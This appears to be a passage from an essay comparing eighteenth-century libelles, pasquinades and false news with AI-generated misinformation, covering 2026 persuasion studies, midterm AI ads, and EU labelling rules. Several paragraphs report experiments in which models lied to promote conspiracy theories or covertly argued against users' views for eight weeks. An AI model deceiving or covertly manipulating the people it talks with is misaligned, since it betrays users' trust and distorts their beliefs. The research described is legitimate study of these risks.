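In 1788, London's dailies, tri-weeklies and weeklies together produced about 93 issues a week (60, 24 and 9, counting six for each daily), all written by people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that champion debaters in text conversations took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI models produced 294 words in under a second. At those rates, a model could write a separate item for each of the 93 issues in about a minute and a half. A debater would need almost two and a half hours to write 93 much shorter items.

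AI has made text almost free to produce, but it has reduced the cost of persuading people much less. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching voters. They put AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, against $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving of between a quarter and a half. This is roughly what one would expect if attention is the main constraint, as Simon argued with Altay and Mercier in 2023.

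Their argument mostly leaves out one use of cheap text. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer and whistleblower, points out in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that someone can keep altering a post slightly until a version gets past the platform's moderators. AI makes an old method much more efficient here. The Paris print sellers also altered the monster a little each time, but they had to pay an engraver for every new plate.

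### Personalisation and authorship

The song that helped to ruin Maurepas needed to reach only the king and his mistress, so slander for a very small audience is not new. AI might add the ability to target millions of people at once, each with a different message. So far, the evidence that tailoring messages makes them more persuasive is weak. Simon describes a study in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political topics with 19 language models. Models that packed more facts into their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. But we can infer little from an average over thousands of ordinary voters about how a message would affect one powerful reader, which is the case that mattered in 1749.

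Authorship was hard to trace in the eighteenth century, as the Paris police found with the ode of 1749, and it still is. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. The operatives were trying to place the stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that legitimate outlets were publishing the stories.

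London papers printed paragraphs without bylines, so a false byline is a new disguise, though novelists and pamphleteers used false names long before AI. In total, the operation produced about as many stories as London produced newspaper issues in a single week of 1788. Using AI helped to expose it, because the operatives worked through a company that could see what they were doing. Operatives who ran a model on their own computers would avoid that scrutiny.

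### Conversation with the reader

The best candidate for something new in kind is a chatbot's ability to answer individual doubters while reaching thousands of people. The men under the Tree of Cracow could answer a doubter too, but each could talk to only a few people at a time. A pamphlet could reach thousands, but readers who doubted it got no reply.

Several experiments suggest this matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the large British study that Simon describes, a conversation with an AI model was 41% or 52% more persuasive, depending on the model, than a single message it wrote. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

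Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI can persuade people better than skilled human persuaders can. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. For the main tests, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers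 raised them by about 7 pence.

The researchers then slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length. Under these limits, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 at full speed. Its advantage over skilled people therefore seems to come from quantity, which is a difference of degree even if the machine is new.

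The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

All these studies measure persuasion, which is not the same as deception. A chatbot that uses accurate figures to change someone's mind about a tax has not misinformed them. Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to measuring misinformation. They found that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

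Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deception more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The models could both raise and lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people trusted AI more after the conversations that promoted a conspiracy. A later correction reversed the effect, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. Conversations promoting a conspiracy also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while those arguing against it had a large effect. This last result is rather encouraging, because canards and libelles spread when people passed them on.

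In these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to argue with a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

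The deception in this study was about the chatbot's purpose, and its arguments could have been true. The small effect may also reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot, more than resistance to its arguments. They might ask about their health or a local candidate more often. Still, how often people encounter such arguments is part of the question. The results fit Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. A one-point effect could decide a close election if this were done to every user of a company's chatbot, but the company would have to take part or fail to notice.

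### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first in the United States in which campaigns used AI-generated advertising on a large scale. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI. In October the project's count reached 220, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the vote and attributes 90% of the advertisements to groups affiliated with the Republicans. The October figures average over $600,000 per advertisement, which suggests that showing a fake to voters is still expensive even when making one is cheap.

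Not all of these advertisements were misinformation, since the count includes any that AI merely enhanced. Some were close to caricature. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, above the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A viewer might take either as a cartoon, as some Parisians presumably took the queen's face on a monster in 1789, but the advertisements look like film and the Parisian image did not. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

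There is little sign that the advertisements decided any election. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and that Republicans lost up and down the ballot. This is limited evidence, because Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a party can lose even if its advertisements help a little. Darnton's claim about the queen has the same problem, since we know what people circulated and how the story ended, but not what would have happened otherwise.

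Advertisements are the form of AI persuasion most like a pamphlet. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns have begun to use AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in experiments have carried over outside them. Every campaign and intelligence agency has had access to the technology, so the lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that the effects have carried over, though a successful covert operation would also leave little evidence.

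### From "old" to "harmless"

When some of those who heard her talk worried that she was underestimating the dangers of AI, Gopnik answered that she did not mean to minimise the stakes and that AI needs regulation. She does not conclude that people will survive false news again just because they have survived it before. In the Science article, Farrell and colleagues write that thinking of large models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because print and markets helped to transform whole societies.

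Simon, Altay and Mercier place the alarm about AI in "an old and broad family of moral panics" about new technology. They base their case on what people read and watch, rather than on earlier panics having been mistaken, which would be poor evidence about this one. They credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals for the rarity of misinformation in wealthy democracies, so their reassurance holds only as long as those people can keep doing their work.

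Misinformation does not have to be new in kind to be dangerous. The 1750 rumour about the children's blood needed no technology, and a crowd killed a policeman. A new kind of misinformation is not necessarily dangerous either. Nobody in the eighteenth century could have argued privately and tirelessly with people in thousands of homes for eight weeks, but when Velez and colleagues did something like this, hardly anyone changed their mind.

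## What governments and readers did about false news, and what that suggests for AI

### Punishment

Roman satirists had mocked Pope Adrian VI since his election. According to the Catholic news site Crux, he ordered his men to throw the statue of Pasquino into the Tiber, but the Curia, the papal administration, stopped him. Its officials knew that the Romans would resent the loss and feared that they would find a more violent outlet.

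Later popes punished or threatened the writers. Niccolò Franco, once Aretino's secretary, wrote verses against Pius V, including a mock inscription that praised him for building a latrine, and the papal authorities hanged him in 1570. More than 150 years later, Benedict XIII posted guards at the Pasquino statue day and night and threatened anyone who wrote a pasquinade with death, which suggests that the hanging had not deterred people. The pasquinades stopped only after 1870, when the popes lost control of Rome.

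The French police did not do much better. Darnton says in his essay for The New York Review of Books that they did their best to repress the nouvellistes, but that demand for inside information kept attracting new ones. One arrest could achieve little, as the case of the widow Stockdorf, a bookseller in Strasbourg, shows. According to Seaward's *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789* (2013), the police put her in the Bastille in November 1771 for bringing banned books to Paris, including *Le Gazetier cuirassé*. In March 1773 they arrested her again for selling libelles about Louis XV and Mme du Barry. They held her for more than four months, tied her up on the Place de Grève with a sign describing her offence, and banned her from Paris and Strasbourg for nine years. That may have finished her business, but the publisher who had apparently supplied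 her was in Maastricht, and the French could only ask the Dutch to search his shop.

### The price of silence

Early in 1772 French officials learned that Morande, who had written *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, was preparing a scandalous life of Mme du Barry in London. They asked the British government to silence him and got little help. They also planned to kidnap him, but he was warned in time, and a London crowd attacked the agents. In March 1774 they sent the playwright Beaumarchais, who bought him off. Morande agreed to burn the whole edition and never to attack the French government in print again, in return for having his debts cleared and receiving 4,000 livres a year. *The Devil in the Holy Water*, Darnton's 2007 essay, puts the settlement at 32,000 livres, roughly a century's pay for a labourer at 1749 wages, on top of the annuity.

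The terms were quite sensible. As the review of Darnton's book in The New York Review of Books points out, the crown could stop Morande's pension at the first sign of misbehaviour, whereas a blackmailer who has spent a lump sum can come back for more. Morande kept the bargain and spent the next two decades informing on other libellistes.

The payment helped du Barry much less. According to the magazine Standpoint, 6,000 volumes were burned in Marylebone, and a few days later Louis XV died of smallpox and she had to leave court. The government had bought only one man's silence, so others could still write about her, and Mairobert's best-selling biography of her appeared the following year.

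The government had also shown that it would pay. Other libellistes knew about such settlements, and some books of the time reported them. Writers began to contact the government, and often the person they proposed to slander, offering to suppress a pamphlet for a fee. Officials could seldom tell whether the pamphlet existed, or whether an author who took the money had destroyed every copy. Since inventing a title took no effort, the fees encouraged writers to make threats more than to write books.

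Jean-Claude Jacquet exploited this most fully. In 1781 the government made him its inspector of foreign books and sent him abroad to buy up libelles. He brought samples to Lenoir, the head of the Paris police, and said that the authors would suppress them for a price. But he was using the money to have libelles written in Paris, printed abroad and shipped back to France. He also reported forthcoming attacks on the foreign minister, Vergennes, and on Maurepas, who had returned to power under Louis XVI. Neither attack appeared, and Seaward thinks Jacquet made them up. The police arrested Jacquet that October, three years after they had caught an inspector of the Paris book trade doing much the same thing.

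Only a few months later, a writer named Cahaisse offered to lead the police to a ring of libellistes around Liège. Cahaisse had written the libelle himself, and an officer who followed his directions to Cologne discovered that two of the five men he had named did not exist.

### Why London was different

French officials could often get their way in the smaller states on their borders. In 1782, under pressure from France and Prussia, the authorities in Neuchâtel jailed three printers for three days and closed their shop for two months because they had published the comte de Mirabeau's attack on arbitrary imprisonment. About 13,000 copies were already on the European market, so the punishment was mainly a warning to others.

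The French had no such influence in London. British writers did not need a censor's permission to publish, and libel law offered no real help to people living abroad. The two governments were also rivals, so British ministers had little reason to protect the French court's reputation. French diplomats lobbied for a change in the law between 1782 and 1784, without success.

Their agents fared no better. In 1783 a police inspector named Receveur went to London to suppress several libelles, including one on the queen's sex life. In the version Darnton retells, Receveur spoke no English and brought handcuffs and a carriage with a secret compartment for a captive. The libellistes exposed him in a broadside that called on Britons to defend their liberty. He then tried to buy them off, but could offer only 150 louis, and they wanted 175. This version comes from *Le Diable dans un bénitier*, a libelle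 by the marquis de Pelleport, one of the blackmailers, who had good reason to make the police look ridiculous. Pierre Manuel later confirmed it from the police archives, although he too made money from scandal. The police caught Pelleport in 1784 only by luring him across the Channel to Boulogne, and kept him in the Bastille for four years.

### Disdain and the customs house

After Receveur's failure, Vergennes changed course. The French ambassador in London had told him that the government would be stronger if it ignored the libellistes. The writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier gave similar advice on the eve of the Revolution, arguing that any response beyond disdain could make them think they were important. Vergennes began to ask whether a pamphlet was circulating in Paris before he acted. When he learned in 1783 that the abbé Duvernet, a former prisoner of the Bastille, had written a libelle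 about Marie-Antoinette, he let the matter drop because there were only a few copies.

Vergennes combined disdain with a much tougher measure, so its separate effect is hard to judge. On 12 June 1783 he ordered that every book imported into France go to Paris first for inspection. Provincial booksellers had to pay for the detour, and one in Lyon complained that this amounted to a total ban on foreign books. The bookseller also listed eleven ways to smuggle them in, but he wanted the order withdrawn and so had a reason to call it useless. Sales records suggest that the order reduced imports. In 1785 and 1786 the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a large Swiss publisher, sent only 2,500 books to western France and almost nothing to the other provinces, although bad debts were also hurting it. The order affected lawful books as well as libelles, and Mercier suspected that its real purpose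 was money. Foreign governments also made disdain easier by arresting some of the writers whom Vergennes ignored, including Duvernet.

Seaward concludes that French censorship could be remarkably successful when it concentrated on a few targets. This fits Burrows's finding that pamphlets against the queen were very hard to obtain before 1789, though the two are not fully independent, since he inspired her interest in the period. But Burrows also argues that pursuing libellistes did political harm by reminding people in both countries that the French lacked freedoms the British enjoyed. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees that chasing them to London made the government look foolish and more repressive than it was, and suggests this may have done more damage than the libelles themselves. So the government probably kept most of the slander out of France, but its methods supported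 the most serious accusation in the libelles, that the king's ministers were despots.

None of these historians applies the lesson to AI, but Vergennes's question about Paris is still useful. An election official who publicly denounces a deepfake that a few hundred people have seen may bring it to a much larger audience. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that most people see very little misinformation, many fakes have reached only a few people. Staying silent would be reckless if a rumour had already reached a crowd, as the one about the children's blood had in 1750.

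### Editors, refutations and libel law

Farrell and colleagues write that slower remedies, such as editors, peer review and libel laws, emerged to temper the effects of print, much as deposit insurance did for markets. These institutions worked with varying success and needed continual revision. People inside and outside the trade had to work at them for a long time; they did not "emerge on their own." This corrects the idea that societies simply get used to a new medium. But the article covers the subject in a few sentences and does not show how much false news any of these institutions prevented.

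Editors can check a story before anyone reads it, and a publisher with a good reputation risks damaging it by printing a false one. But this works only if readers care about accuracy. Henry Bate and William Jackson, for example, made their names in London by being vicious. Peer review governs what scientists publish, so it has little bearing on gossip about a queen.

Writers also answered false or hostile claims by reprinting parts of an opponent's argument and refuting them immediately, as Eloise Davies describes in *How the Print Revolution created a market of ideas* (Engelsberg Ideas). Davies compares this with fact-checking and thinks it often failed because readers who sympathised with the original complained that the refuter had cut it short and missed the point. The English convert Benjamin Carrier said that he became a Catholic partly because the Catholics he met were so unlike the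 ones in Protestant polemics. Davies's examples are mostly religious disputes, in which people were strongly committed to their side. Correction may work better on plain matters of fact, as it did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

In the John Templeton Foundation's paraphrase, Alison Gopnik thinks AI needs legal frameworks similar to libel and liability to clarify who is responsible for misinformation. These would fill a gap, because a person falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot might reasonably blame the company that built it, the business that deployed it or the user who asked the question. A company that expected to pay damages would also have a reason to prevent such errors.

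The eighteenth-century cases suggest two difficulties with relying on liability. First, libel law protects people's reputations, but much misinformation injures nobody in particular. No one could have sued over the monster of Lake Fagua or the Kentucky massacre. Second, libel law is hard to enforce across borders, as Vergennes found. Britain's libel laws were of little use to a victim in Versailles, and a court today would have just as much trouble with an anonymous operator in a country that will not cooperate. Liability should therefore work best against large AI companies, which have assets and can be located.

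### Title pages and labels

French books that had passed the censors carried a notice of official approval and the printer's or bookseller's address at the front, so in principle the police knew whom to hold responsible. Libellistes made fun of these notices. *Le Gazetier cuirassé* was, according to its title page, "printed at a hundred leagues from the Bastille, at the sign of liberty", and Pelleport's *Le Diable dans un bénitier* carried a fake privilege and the address of the royal printing shop. Engelsberg Ideas notes that early-modern writers also attributed works to their enemies to discredit them.

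Officials then had to examine the physical book. In January 1772 Pierre-Michel Hennin, the French representative in Geneva, tried to find out where a second edition of *Le Gazetier cuirassé* came from. The type looked Dutch, but the paper was so poor that it suggested a Swiss printer. But Hennin knew that Dutch printers sometimes used bad paper as a disguise, and after further inquiries he concluded that the edition came from a publisher in Amsterdam. People who examine a suspicious image for traces of AI face the same problem, because a forger who knows which traces they look for can add or remove them.

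The transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require something a little like an imprint. Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that providers of certain AI systems must make sure people know when they are dealing with one, and must put a machine-readable mark on some synthetic output. Those who use the systems must disclose deepfakes and label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the date marking starts, presumably because some providers had longer to comply.

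Neither Kovalchuk nor Darnton compares these labels with title pages, but the two differ in an important way. An honest imprint identified someone who would answer for the text, while an AI label describes only how the text was made. A chatbot's accurate summary may therefore need a label even though a lie typed by a person does not. The Act partly allows for this difference. Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, counts four ways publishers may avoid labelling. Under Article 50 itself, AI-generated text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A responsible publisher then takes the place of a label, which is close to the old idea of an imprint.

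The shared weakness is that people who want to deceive will not comply. A propagandist can leave off the label or use software that adds no mark, just as Morande invented an address. Labels might make unlabelled fakes more convincing if people assume that anything synthetic will be labelled. Kovalchuk expects the rules to improve transparency and accountability but not to deal with the broader threats to European democracies on their own, which seems about right.

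Provenance, a record of where something came from, can give readers access to the originals as well as a label. When Manuel published his extracts from the police archives in 1790, he put his own name and a real address on the title page and said he had deposited the originals at a Paris club, where any citizen could check them. A sceptical reader could then verify that a report was genuine, but not that the police spy who wrote it had told the truth. Manuel also chose which papers to print, including a great many about priests in brothels.

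### What the censors were protecting

The French government targeted works that embarrassed the royal family and ministers, whether or not they were false, so its record is a poor guide to what works against misinformation. Mirabeau wrote his book on arbitrary imprisonment while he was himself imprisoned by the king's order. In 1782 the French had a Genevan publisher, Jean Abram Nouffer, locked up for nearly a month over a work that complained, among other things, about Marie-Antoinette's extravagance. Its figures may have been wild, but she did spend lavishly. Even the book that Morande burned probably contained a good deal of truth about du Barry's past. The successful censorship that Seaward describes protected the powerful from print, and a modern government with broad powers over AI misinformation could be tempted to use them in the same way.

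Paying libellistes to suppress their work depended on conditions that AI has largely removed. Burrows could identify only sixteen libellistes in London over more than thirty years. Beaumarchais could bargain with Morande because Morande held the whole edition and could burn it. Nobody has such control over a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and paying one of them to stop would leave the others free to continue.

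A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see what users ask for, as OpenAI did with the Iranian operatives, and a government can fine the company. The company can also instruct the model to use only accurate information, as Costello and colleagues did, but someone with a downloaded copy can leave that instruction out.
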